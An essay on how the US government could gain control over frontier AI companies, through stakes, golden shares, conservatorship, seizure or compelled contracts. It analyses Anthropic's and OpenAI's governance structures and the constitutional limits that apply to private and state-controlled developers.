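A government can gain influence as a shareholder, but the size of its holding is a poor guide to how much influence it gains. In 2025 the U.S. government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Intel had been due to receive. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The same year, it paid nothing for a single golden share in U.S. Steel. That share lets the president choose one director and block certain decisions, including some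 plant closures, moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh and transferring production abroad.

The government had leverage over U.S. Steel because a Japanese company, Nippon Steel, needed approval to buy it. The government doesn't have that leverage over an American AI company that isn't selling itself to foreigners, though large foreign investments in the company might provide it. Without that leverage, the government can get a golden share only if the company agrees or Congress requires it.

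On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and called the prospect "a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before then. OpenAI reportedly offered 5 per cent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted about 20 private companies in which the administration already held shares, warrants or golden shares.

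Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced three days before Trump's remarks, goes much further, though it had not become law by December 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give the public dividends, votes and seats on company boards. Opponents could challenge the law as a seizure of property disguised as a tax, or as a direct tax that is not divided among the states by population, as the Constitution requires. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Congress may tax holdings without dividing the tax in this way.

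Even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to protect the company. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents projecting a loss of $14 billion in 2026 and asks whether a public stake would amount to a bailout. A Treasury that had invested billions in one developer might hesitate to let a regulator block that developer's next model, and might treat its competitors less fairly. Both would weaken outside checks on the company while its own board continued as before.

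### Conservatorship

In a conservatorship, an official takes over the powers of a company's directors and shareholders without buying the company. Congress gave regulators the authority to do this with banks and, in 2008, with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. No existing law clearly allows it for an AI company.

A new law would have to specify what triggers the takeover, who carries it out and how it ends. The trigger might be a security breach, a refusal to follow safety orders or imminent bankruptcy. Congress could also sharply limit the role of judges, as it did in the 2008 law, which gives the company 30 days to challenge the appointment of a conservator and then bars courts from restraining most of the conservator's actions. A similar clause for AI companies would remove the board and weaken the courts at the same time.

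If the government took over an AI company, the owners might demand compensation. Federal courts have rejected such claims from the owners of failed banks, partly because people who invest in banks know that regulators can take them over. Investors who bought into an AI company before Congress passed a law allowing takeovers could say they never accepted that risk.

### Seizure and the steel case

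The leading case on presidential seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a planned national steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of weapons. On 8 April 1952 he ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States, under his instructions. Truman informed Congress, which took no action.

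The companies went to court at once. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. Being commander in chief didn't entitle Truman to take private property to prevent a strike at home. Truman gave back the mills, and the workers went on strike.

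Congress had provided some powers of seizure at the time, including Title II of the Defense Production Act. The administration chose not to use Title II, calling its procedure too cumbersome, and the title expired the following year.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion than on Black's. Jackson agreed with the result but thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and he described three situations.

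1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own constitutional powers plus everything Congress can delegate. A court should strike the action down only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. The president can rely only on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority or in which nobody is sure who has it. Congress's inaction may encourage the president to act, and the result is likely to depend on events more than on abstract legal theory.
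3. Congress has expressly or implicitly opposed it. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the subject, and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no right to interfere.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had written specific rules for seizing property, and Truman had not followed them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize companies during labour disputes.

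A valid priority order to an AI company under the Defense Production Act would fall into the first category. If the president sent officials to supervise a laboratory during a cyberattack and no statute addressed the subject, that might fall into the second. A seizure of the laboratory would probably belong in the third, because Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953. But the government could reasonably argue for the second, because letting a law lapse is weaker evidence of opposition than voting down a proposal, and Congress was not considering AI at the time.

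The government might also cite the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still allows the president to take over a plant if its owner refuses a compulsory order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose model sold to millions of people fits this description poorly, though a version built for the military fits it better.

*Youngstown* would be less useful to an AI company than to a steelmaker. That case took 55 days, and the companies got their mills back. If officials copied a model's weights on the first day, a court could order them to delete the copies two months later, but the company would have trouble checking that they had. The case also helps only a company willing to sue. If a chief executive agreed to a takeover, perhaps in exchange for a senior position, shareholders or directors would have to sue instead, and they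 might struggle to show that they had the right to do so.

### What the owners would receive

If Congress did authorise a seizure, the government would have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars it from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Courts read "public use" broadly, so the owners would have little chance of stopping a takeover on that ground. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, which suggests that model weights can too.

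Just compensation usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Suppose a frontier company is worth $1 trillion, a round figure in line with discussion of OpenAI's and Anthropic's stock market plans in 2026. That is about 21 times the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Lichtenberg reported for Anthropic in May.

The owners might get less than the full trillion. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat the government took during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay for a rise in price that its own wartime demand had caused. If a court decided that a tenth of the company's value came from such demand, compensation would fall to $900 billion. Owners are also entitled to interest on late payment, and two years at 4 per cent simple interest would add $72 billion, for a total of $972 billion.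 That is about 32 times the Pentagon's whole budget request for Defense Production Act programmes in fiscal year 2027, which was about $30.4 billion, and only Congress could provide the money.

However, the government has cheaper ways to take control. If it seizes a business temporarily, it pays for the use of the business and for losses it causes. In 1943 the government ran Pewee Coal's mine for several months to keep production going, and the company later won a little over $2,000 for losses from a wage increase the government had imposed. A government that took a secret copy of an AI model and let the company keep selling its own might argue that it owed only a licence fee.

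Regulation costs the government even less. Courts don't usually require compensation when a rule only reduces what a business is worth. They look at how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations and what kind of action the government took. The government would almost certainly owe nothing for delaying a product by 30 days. The Takings Clause therefore gives officials a financial reason to prefer soft nationalization, in which the owners keep their shares and the government controls many of the decisions it cares about.

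### Whether hard nationalization is likely or necessary

The 2024 argument that hard nationalization was unlikely relied heavily on practical obstacles. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry, and the laboratories inside companies such as Google were closely tied to the rest of the business. A takeover could wipe out shareholder value, set off years of litigation and slow American research during a race with China.

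Critics answered that this treats AI as an ordinary industry. If the president and Congress came to believe that a company was about to build something that could decide a war or escape human control, they would risk a large expense or a difficult lawsuit to take over the company, or to impose so many controls that the difference hardly mattered. Defenders of the soft view replied that politicians' alarm would probably build over several years. Politicians would try the milder measures first, and how much further they went would depend on whether those worked.

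Events up to December 2026 fit the soft account better, but they do not test the critics' main claim, which is about what a much more frightened government would do.

The softer measures give the executive branch early knowledge of new models, influence over their release and favourable terms for its own use. They are much less suited to directing a company's research, dismissing its managers or merging it with a rival, so a government that wanted those powers would have reason to seek ownership or a conservatorship. It might not need either to use AI for surveillance or war, since a copy of a good model and a permissive contract would be enough.

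Soft nationalization puts fewer checks on presidential power than hard nationalization does, a disadvantage its supporters tend to overlook. Hard nationalization would require Congress to pass a law and provide a very large sum of money, and it would give the owners strong reason to sue. A president can press a company to delay a model or accept new contract terms without any of this, and the public may never hear about it. The company's board stays in place, but it may decide that conceding quietly is safer than fighting the government, which is its largest regulator and one of its most important customers.

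## Company boards, charters and benefit trusts

Whether a board gives in quietly to a government depends partly on who elected the directors and what the law lets them consider besides money. Shareholders usually elect a company's directors and can replace them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, bodies with a public mission choose most or all of the directors. The founders effectively choose them at Google, Meta and SpaceX.

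### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

The trust owns a single share of a special class, Class T. The share pays no dividends and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business. But it lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October before listing on Nasdaq. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this majority is four of the seven directors. The trustees also choose their successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

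The founders control most other shareholder decisions. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share, owned by a company that belongs to seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the trust's directors, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast its votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

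Outside investors have little say in the company. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of it after the listing and Google owned 13.4 per cent, but Zinner notes that both hold non-voting stock.

The trust's majority of four seats in seven is less secure than it looks. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that if the trust fills one particular seat of the four, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors there, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust can therefore freely choose only three directors, the same number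 as the founders.

A vacancy can also weaken the trust's control of the board. In October 2026, one of the trust's seats was empty, leaving three trust directors on a board of six. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force just before the listing let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the listing charter kept that rule, an empty trust seat gives the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie.

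### Changing the trust

The trust has no expiry date, but it can be changed. The pre-listing charter allowed Anthropic to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities in several classes of shareholders. The trust also has its own founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in early October. Anthropic's first description of the trust mentioned "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without the trustees' agreement.

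Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the executives whom the trust is supposed to supervise can weaken it, but only with their staff's support. A government that wanted the trust overruled might not need a new law if it could persuade four founders and enough of the workforce.

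The filing also warns investors about the government. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts this risk in its headline alongside the founders' votes and the company's losses. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) had raised the subject in June, days after the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because investors now had to consider that officials could shut the business down.

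Such a warning mainly protects the company from investors who might later complain that they weren't told. It gives directors no additional right to resist. Listing exposes more of the company's affairs to the public, but secrecy can limit this. For example, federal securities law lets agency heads, acting on the president's authority, excuse a company from some duties to keep accounting records in matters of national security.

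### Who can enforce a public mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as Anthropic's main addition to this corporate form. The form lets directors put the mission ahead of profit in a particular decision, and the trustees, who elect most of the directors, want them to do so.

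The duty is hard to enforce. Delaware judges accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and reached a result that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue under the provision, so people harmed by the company's models can't. The shareholders need to own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

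Anthropic's listing lowered that threshold. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, a 2 per cent stake would have cost $30 billion. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million, would be enough. Thousands of investors could now bring a case, though many of them would rather complain that the board had given up too much profit.

The trust's single share falls short of both thresholds, so unless some other document gives it a right to sue, it has to enforce the mission by replacing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, claims that the trust can stop company decisions. This is best understood as referring to its power to replace directors, because the known charter terms let the trust choose the people who vote on most decisions but give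 it no general veto.

### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held about 26 per cent of the new company at the time, roughly as much as Microsoft. The foundation controls the company through special stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them.

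The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose the change. It gave them several undertakings:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
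- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the information that directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
- Both attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

These terms give OpenAI's mission a public enforcer that owns no shares, which Anthropic's mission lacks. Either attorney general could go to court over a broken undertaking, and neither works for the president. But they would first need to find out about the breach, and people inside OpenAI control most of the evidence. When the undertakings took effect, every foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. A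 second outside director would make only a modest difference.

### Companies that founders control

Google, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable body.

| Company | Who decides board elections | Public mission that binds directors | Outside body with power over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | Yes | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Yes | The foundation, under two attorneys general |
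| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through the parent company Alphabet | No | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No | None |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | No | None |

Page and Brin together hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes, and Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of Meta's. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, tried for years to negotiate a more independent legal structure. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, so Alphabet's board is the only board that could refuse a government on the laboratory's behalf.

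Musk's AI company, xAI, started as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status in 2024 without announcing it, and SpaceX took the company over in early 2026. Delaware now lets a company drop the status with the approval of its board and a simple majority of its voting stock, unless its charter requires more. At Anthropic, directors elected by the trust could block such a proposal before it reached a founders' vote.

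Directors of an ordinary company have plenty of freedom to refuse a government contract. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Meta's board should have protected its shareholders' other investments from the harm Meta did to the wider economy, because the directors' duty was to the value of Meta itself. But a board can nearly always justify a refusal as protecting that value, for instance because foreign customers would leave or engineers would resign.

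### An any-lawful-use demand

Suppose the Department of War asks all five companies to let it use their models for anything the law allows. Every board can legally refuse, because no law requires a company to accept a contract just because the government proposes it. Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI can cite the company's mission to justify refusing, even if it loses money. At the other three companies, a founder who wants the contract can replace directors who oppose it.

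The mission is much less useful for stopping a board from accepting. Directors could conclude that a well-armed democracy benefits humanity, and a judge would probably let that conclusion stand. OpenAI's stricter rule might make a difference, because it bars its directors from considering lost revenue in decisions about safety or security. But it isn't obvious that domestic surveillance counts as a safety question, and the directors would be the first to decide.

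Anthropic's trust keeps its legal power to remove directors who sign a classified contract, subject to the special rule for one seat, but to use that power in practice it has to know what they signed. Two of its trustees have national security backgrounds: Richard Fontaine runs a think tank in the field, and Christopher Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. Either may hold a security clearance, but to read a particular contract they would also need officials to accept that they need to see it.

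### A government golden share

A government that bought ordinary Anthropic shares would gain little power over the company. A tenth of the voting stock open to the public would give it just under 5 per cent of the general vote and no say over the trust's four seats. A golden share could give it much more power.

Directors may refuse to create a golden share unless Congress imposes one. Creating one normally requires approval from the board and then the shareholders, although some charters let the board issue special stock alone. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could block the proposal in the board vote, and any four founders could block it in the shareholder vote. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve it for the shareholders by himself.

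Adding one government director to Anthropic's present board of seven would end the trust's majority, leaving it with four of eight seats. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorised board, so the company would have to either add another trust seat as well, giving the trust five of nine, or amend the charter.

A government veto could do more damage than a government seat on the board. If officials could block the withdrawal of a model already in use, the trust would keep all its board seats, but its directors could no longer stop an agency from using the model to compile lists of political opponents. A suit to enforce the mission would be little help, because the directors would no longer have the power that such a suit could accuse them of misusing.

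OpenAI would face an additional obstacle because a government seat on its board conflicts with the foundation's sole right to appoint directors. OpenAI would have to amend its arrangements and notify both attorneys general in advance. The attorneys general could contest a deal that OpenAI had made voluntarily, but they couldn't overrule an act of Congress.

### A compelled contract

The board loses its right to refuse when the government issues a valid order under the Defense Production Act. Delaware courts treat deliberately breaking the law as bad faith, even when the directors believe it will benefit the company. A public mission in the company's charter doesn't change this, because a charter can't override a federal statute.

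Directors can still argue that the order is invalid. After the Department of War threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that an order's validity depends on exactly what the government demands and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. The board decides whether to make that argument in court, which may be the most important power it has left.

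The Act gives directors a reason not to contest an order. Under the Act, people who comply with an order are not liable for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Directors therefore risk very little by obeying a doubtful order, but may go to prison for wilfully disobeying a valid one. Shareholders who sued the board for abandoning its mission would have almost no chance of recovering money.

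The trust can still elect directors who will challenge the order, though it can't lawfully tell them to ignore it. It may also have a right to advance notice. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. If the government demanded the weights, that clause would let trustees ask questions before the company handed over a copy, unless a secrecy order prevented the company from telling them.

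OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could try to halt a model release that the government had ordered. But the committee's authority comes from commitments to state officials, and a valid federal order would override those commitments.

### Full state ownership

If Congress authorised a takeover and the government acquired all of Anthropic's shares, including the trust's Class T stock, officials would choose every director and could dismiss any who refused an instruction. The public mission could remain in place for a while. According to KSL, directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquires the Class T stock.

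By then, though, the government would be the only shareholder able to sue over a breach. The mission would remain a legal duty until the government amended the charter to remove it, but no one else could enforce it.

A government could instead take the models, data centres and staff but leave the company's shares alone. The trust would keep all its legal rights, including the right to elect four of the seven directors, but the company would have a large compensation claim in place of its frontier models. Under a conservatorship, the trust could still elect directors, but they would have no powers.

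OpenAI's foundation would probably survive either kind of takeover as a charity. The attorneys general could supervise how it spent its compensation, but its safety committee could no longer withhold models unless the new law gave the committee a role. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk would lose their AI divisions but might keep the rest of their businesses, which could make them more willing than Anthropic's founders to negotiate a price.

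### The November 2023 objection

All of this may overrate boards and trusts, which can be weak checks even when no government is trying to take over. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, where a nonprofit board controlled the company in November 2023. Its directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors, and they could legally dismiss the chief executive.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*.

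OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, but the dismissal lasted only four days. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

OpenAI's board also handled Sam Altman's dismissal badly. It gave the public almost no explanation, warned Microsoft only at the last moment, and appointed two interim chief executives within three days. A better-prepared board might have lasted longer, but it would still have depended on staff and investors who could take their labour and money elsewhere.

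Anthropic's trust has the same problem, plus one that OpenAI's directors did not have. The trust's four directors could vote to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, but they couldn't remove him from the board, because the founders' share controls his seat. He and three other founders could still decide shareholder votes while the trust's directors looked for a replacement.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 casts more doubt on boards as a check on executives than as a check on governments. OpenAI's directors were fighting a popular chief executive. When the Department of War pressed Anthropic in February 2026, its chief executive refused, so the directors only had to support him.

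A weak board can still be useful when a government makes an unlawful demand. Directors can ask for the demand in writing and take legal advice. If they vote against it, officials must either drop the matter or issue a formal order that a court can review. Even a delay of a few weeks can give legislators time to react. The board helps much less if the government already has a copy of the model.

The company can also go to court. Citizens who fear surveillance often can't, because judges require them to show that it has affected them personally, whereas a company that has lost contracts can easily prove its injury. The timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, from the investor site AllMind, lists a federal district court ruling in August 2026 that the government's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. There might have been no ruling if the board had been unwilling to support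 the lawsuit.

### Rebuilding after a return

If the state later sold a frontier company back to private owners, the old safeguards would not automatically return. Suppose the government had bought all of Anthropic's shares and cancelled the trust's shares. To restore the trust's role, the buyers would need to write a new charter with a new Class T share, and someone would have to choose the first trustees. The existing trustees now choose new ones, but if that succession had been broken, the choice might fall to the government as seller, which could pick people unlikely to examine what it had done.

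A temporary takeover could cause similar damage without abolishing anything. Trustees serve one-year terms, so if officials kept them from meeting for more than a year, all their terms would expire, unless the trust's agreement lets them stay until replaced. If five of the seven founders left the holding company during the takeover, the founders' share would lapse 90 days later. Public shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust didn't choose, in three groups with staggered terms. A law authorising the takeover could suspend both time limits, but lawmakers would have to anticipate the problem before passing it.

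OpenAI's undertakings might be harder to obtain again. The two attorneys general obtained them because OpenAI needed their cooperation to reorganise. They would have much less leverage over a sale by the federal government, particularly if Congress had set the terms.

A government would also have a financial reason not to restore the company's mission clause and trust before selling it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to value its stock at a discount. A treasury trying to recover what it had spent on a takeover might therefore get a better price without them. The simplest protection would be to write both into the law authorising the takeover, while the owners still controlled the company and could negotiate.

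## Constitutional limits and private developers

The US Constitution is far harder to change than a company's charter, but it mostly restrains governments. BeVier and Harrison (2010, *Virginia Law Review*) say it consists "overwhelmingly of rules about government". The Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids anyone to keep slaves, is the best-known exception.

Suppose a president orders an agency to search millions of chatbot conversations for critics and cut off their access. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for their opinions, and the Fourth restricts the search. The Fifth requires due process, such as notice and a hearing, before the federal government takes away someone's liberty or property. If the chatbot company's chief executive does the same to the company's critics, none of these amendments applies. Users might have a claim under a privacy statute or the terms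 of service, but legislators can repeal the statute and the company can rewrite the terms.

### When a private company counts as the government

Courts use the state action doctrine to decide when to treat private conduct as the government's own. The doctrine covers federal, state and local government. The Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution describes it as generally easy to apply, apart from some borderline cases, but a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that the whole doctrine may be "conceptually incoherent".

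The ruling most favorable to people challenging a company is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). Chickasaw, Alabama, looked like an ordinary town but belonged to a shipbuilding company. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was convicted of trespass for handing out religious literature on its sidewalk. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction, holding that a company that runs a whole town must respect free speech there, as a public town must.

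Later rulings make it very hard to argue that an AI company with hundreds of millions of users is comparable. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company cut off Catherine Jackson's supply without a hearing. The company held a state licence, was heavily regulated and had little competition, but the Court still ruled against Jackson. A company performs a public function only if the task has traditionally belonged to the state alone, which is not true of answering questions or writing software. Regulation matters only if it closely connects the state to the particular decision.

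Public money doesn't create that connection either. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) concerned nursing homes that moved patients to cheaper care without a hearing. The state paid the medical bills of more than 90 per cent of the patients. The Court held that the state is responsible for a private decision only if it coerces the decision, or encourages it so strongly that the choice is really the state's. The patients lost because doctors and administrators had used their own professional judgment to decide on the transfers.

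In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had encouraged them by removing legal obstacles, making clear that it wanted the tests and seeking access to the results. It then upheld the testing as reasonable.

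In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against two film-makers who had sued the private non-profit running New York's public-access television channels after it suspended them. The Court listed the main ways a private body can become a state actor: performing a traditional and exclusive public function, acting under government compulsion, or acting jointly with the government. According to Justia's summary of the case, the Court held that a government licence, contract or monopoly, or extensive regulation, doesn't by itself make a company a state actor. A frontier developer could therefore have all four and still not be a state actor.

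While these cases mostly concern particular decisions, the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) concerns whole companies. Amtrak, the passenger railway, had rejected a political billboard display by the artist Michael Lebron. The law that set up Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency. The Court nevertheless held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Congress's declaration could determine which statutes applied to Amtrak but not whether the Constitution did, because otherwise a government could escape its constitutional obligations just by forming a company. Lebron still lost the case, since an appeals court later found it reasonable for Amtrak to keep political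 advertising off that billboard.

### Rights that companies hold against the government

A private company has constitutional rights that a government agency lacks. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back for fuller analysis, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state can't interfere merely to get what it considers a better balance of views.

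McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, make a similar argument about the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe the values and behaviour they train into their models. They regard passages that express a company's distinctive values, such as those on when a model may report wrongdoing, as protected speech. Routine provisions, such as taking care with medical advice, are easier to regulate. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that when a company leaves choices to machine learning, the result may be hard to connect to any human being's speech. McMullan and Frazier answer that identifiable people write these documents, whatever happens to the text in training. They accept that a sufficiently narrow national security law might still survive a constitutional challenge.

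The government has more freedom as a customer. McMullan and Frazier point out that it can refuse to buy models whose values it dislikes. But in a 2013 case about grants for fighting AIDS, the Court stopped the government from using its money to control what recipients said outside the programme it was funding. An AI company could cite that ruling if officials made a military contract conditional on changes to its public chatbot.

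Officials can also violate the First Amendment by pressuring someone's business partners. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pushed insurers to drop it, partly by offering one of them leniency over unrelated violations. The Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if proven, would be unlawful coercion. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not made the violation clear enough.

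Coercion is harder to prove for someone who wasn't part of the exchange between officials and the company. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, because they hadn't shown that particular officials had caused particular platforms to restrict their posts, or that it was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had started doing so before some of their communications with officials.

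The same problem would arise if White House staff quietly asked an AI company to make its model evasive about a scandal. A user who noticed the evasive answers would have to show that they resulted from the officials' request rather than the company's own caution. The company's managers would know, but might prefer not to tell anyone.

Due process protects companies too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) advises that if Congress requires licences for AI models, it should specify when a developer becomes entitled to one, because the government can't take away an entitlement without fair procedure. It also suggests exempting the licensing rules from the normal public comment period so that they can keep up with the technology. But outsiders would then get less warning of licence conditions that favoured a president's allies.

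### Five developers

If a developer searches its users' conversations for political opinions and closes the accounts of people it dislikes, its constitutional duties depend on how the government is involved.

| Developer | Closing accounts over political opinions (First Amendment) | Searching conversations (Fourth Amendment) | Closing accounts without a hearing (Fifth Amendment) |
|---|---|---|---|
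| Fully private | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Private, with a 5 per cent government stake | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Private, under a compelled contract | Limited if the government required it | Limited if the government required or strongly encouraged it | Limited if the government required it |
| Government permanently appoints most directors | Limited, if *Lebron* applies | Limited, if *Lebron* applies | Limited, if *Lebron* applies and users have a legal entitlement to the service |
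| Government laboratory | Limited | Limited | Limited, if users have a legal entitlement to the service |

Under *Jackson*, constitutional limits on government do not apply to a fully private company, even if people can hardly live without its product. A court might decide differently if the company took over something only governments do, such as running an election.

A 5 per cent government stake, like the one described in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), would not by itself subject an AI company to constitutional limits. The government's stake in Intel relied on an existing law, the CHIPS Act, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) predicts that a deal with an AI lab would need a new one. Even with such a law, a small shareholder without control of the board is much further from running the company than the state was from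 running the nursing homes in *Blum*. But officials might use the relationship to demand a particular decision, which could then count as the government's.

Under a compelled contract, courts have to look at each decision separately. An order to reserve computing time for the army doesn't involve users' opinions or privacy. If the order also requires the company to report on its users' politics, the Fourth Amendment applies to the search. Under *Skinner*, it might apply even if officials only hinted strongly that they wanted the search. The rest of the company's business remains private. If the company searches conversations entirely on its own initiative and offers the results to the police, the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't cover the search, although privacy statutes may restrict sharing them.

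When the government permanently appoints most of a company's directors, everything the company does may count as government action, including running a consumer chatbot. Board seats therefore matter more than shares. Suppose Congress set a public objective for Anthropic and gave the president permanent power to fill four of its seven board seats. A court could well treat Anthropic as part of the government even if private investors still owned every share. If the government bought 49 per cent of the shares but appointed no directors, Anthropic would almost certainly remain private. A larger shareholding matters mainly because it usually lets its owner elect the board.

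The comparison with Amtrak is imperfect because Congress created Amtrak but would only be reorganising an existing AI company. A government that got its seats by contract, without a special law, would have an even stronger argument that *Lebron* doesn't apply. But when the Supreme Court returned to Amtrak in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the reality of federal control and supervision prevailed over Congress's disclaimer, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015).

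Senator Sanders's bill to put half of the largest AI companies' stock in a public fund would test this. According to Fortune (2026), the government would get voting shares and "equal board seats", which it could use to block harmful decisions. Half the seats is just short of the board majority in *Lebron*, so the government could block almost anything a company did without the company clearly taking on the government's constitutional duties.

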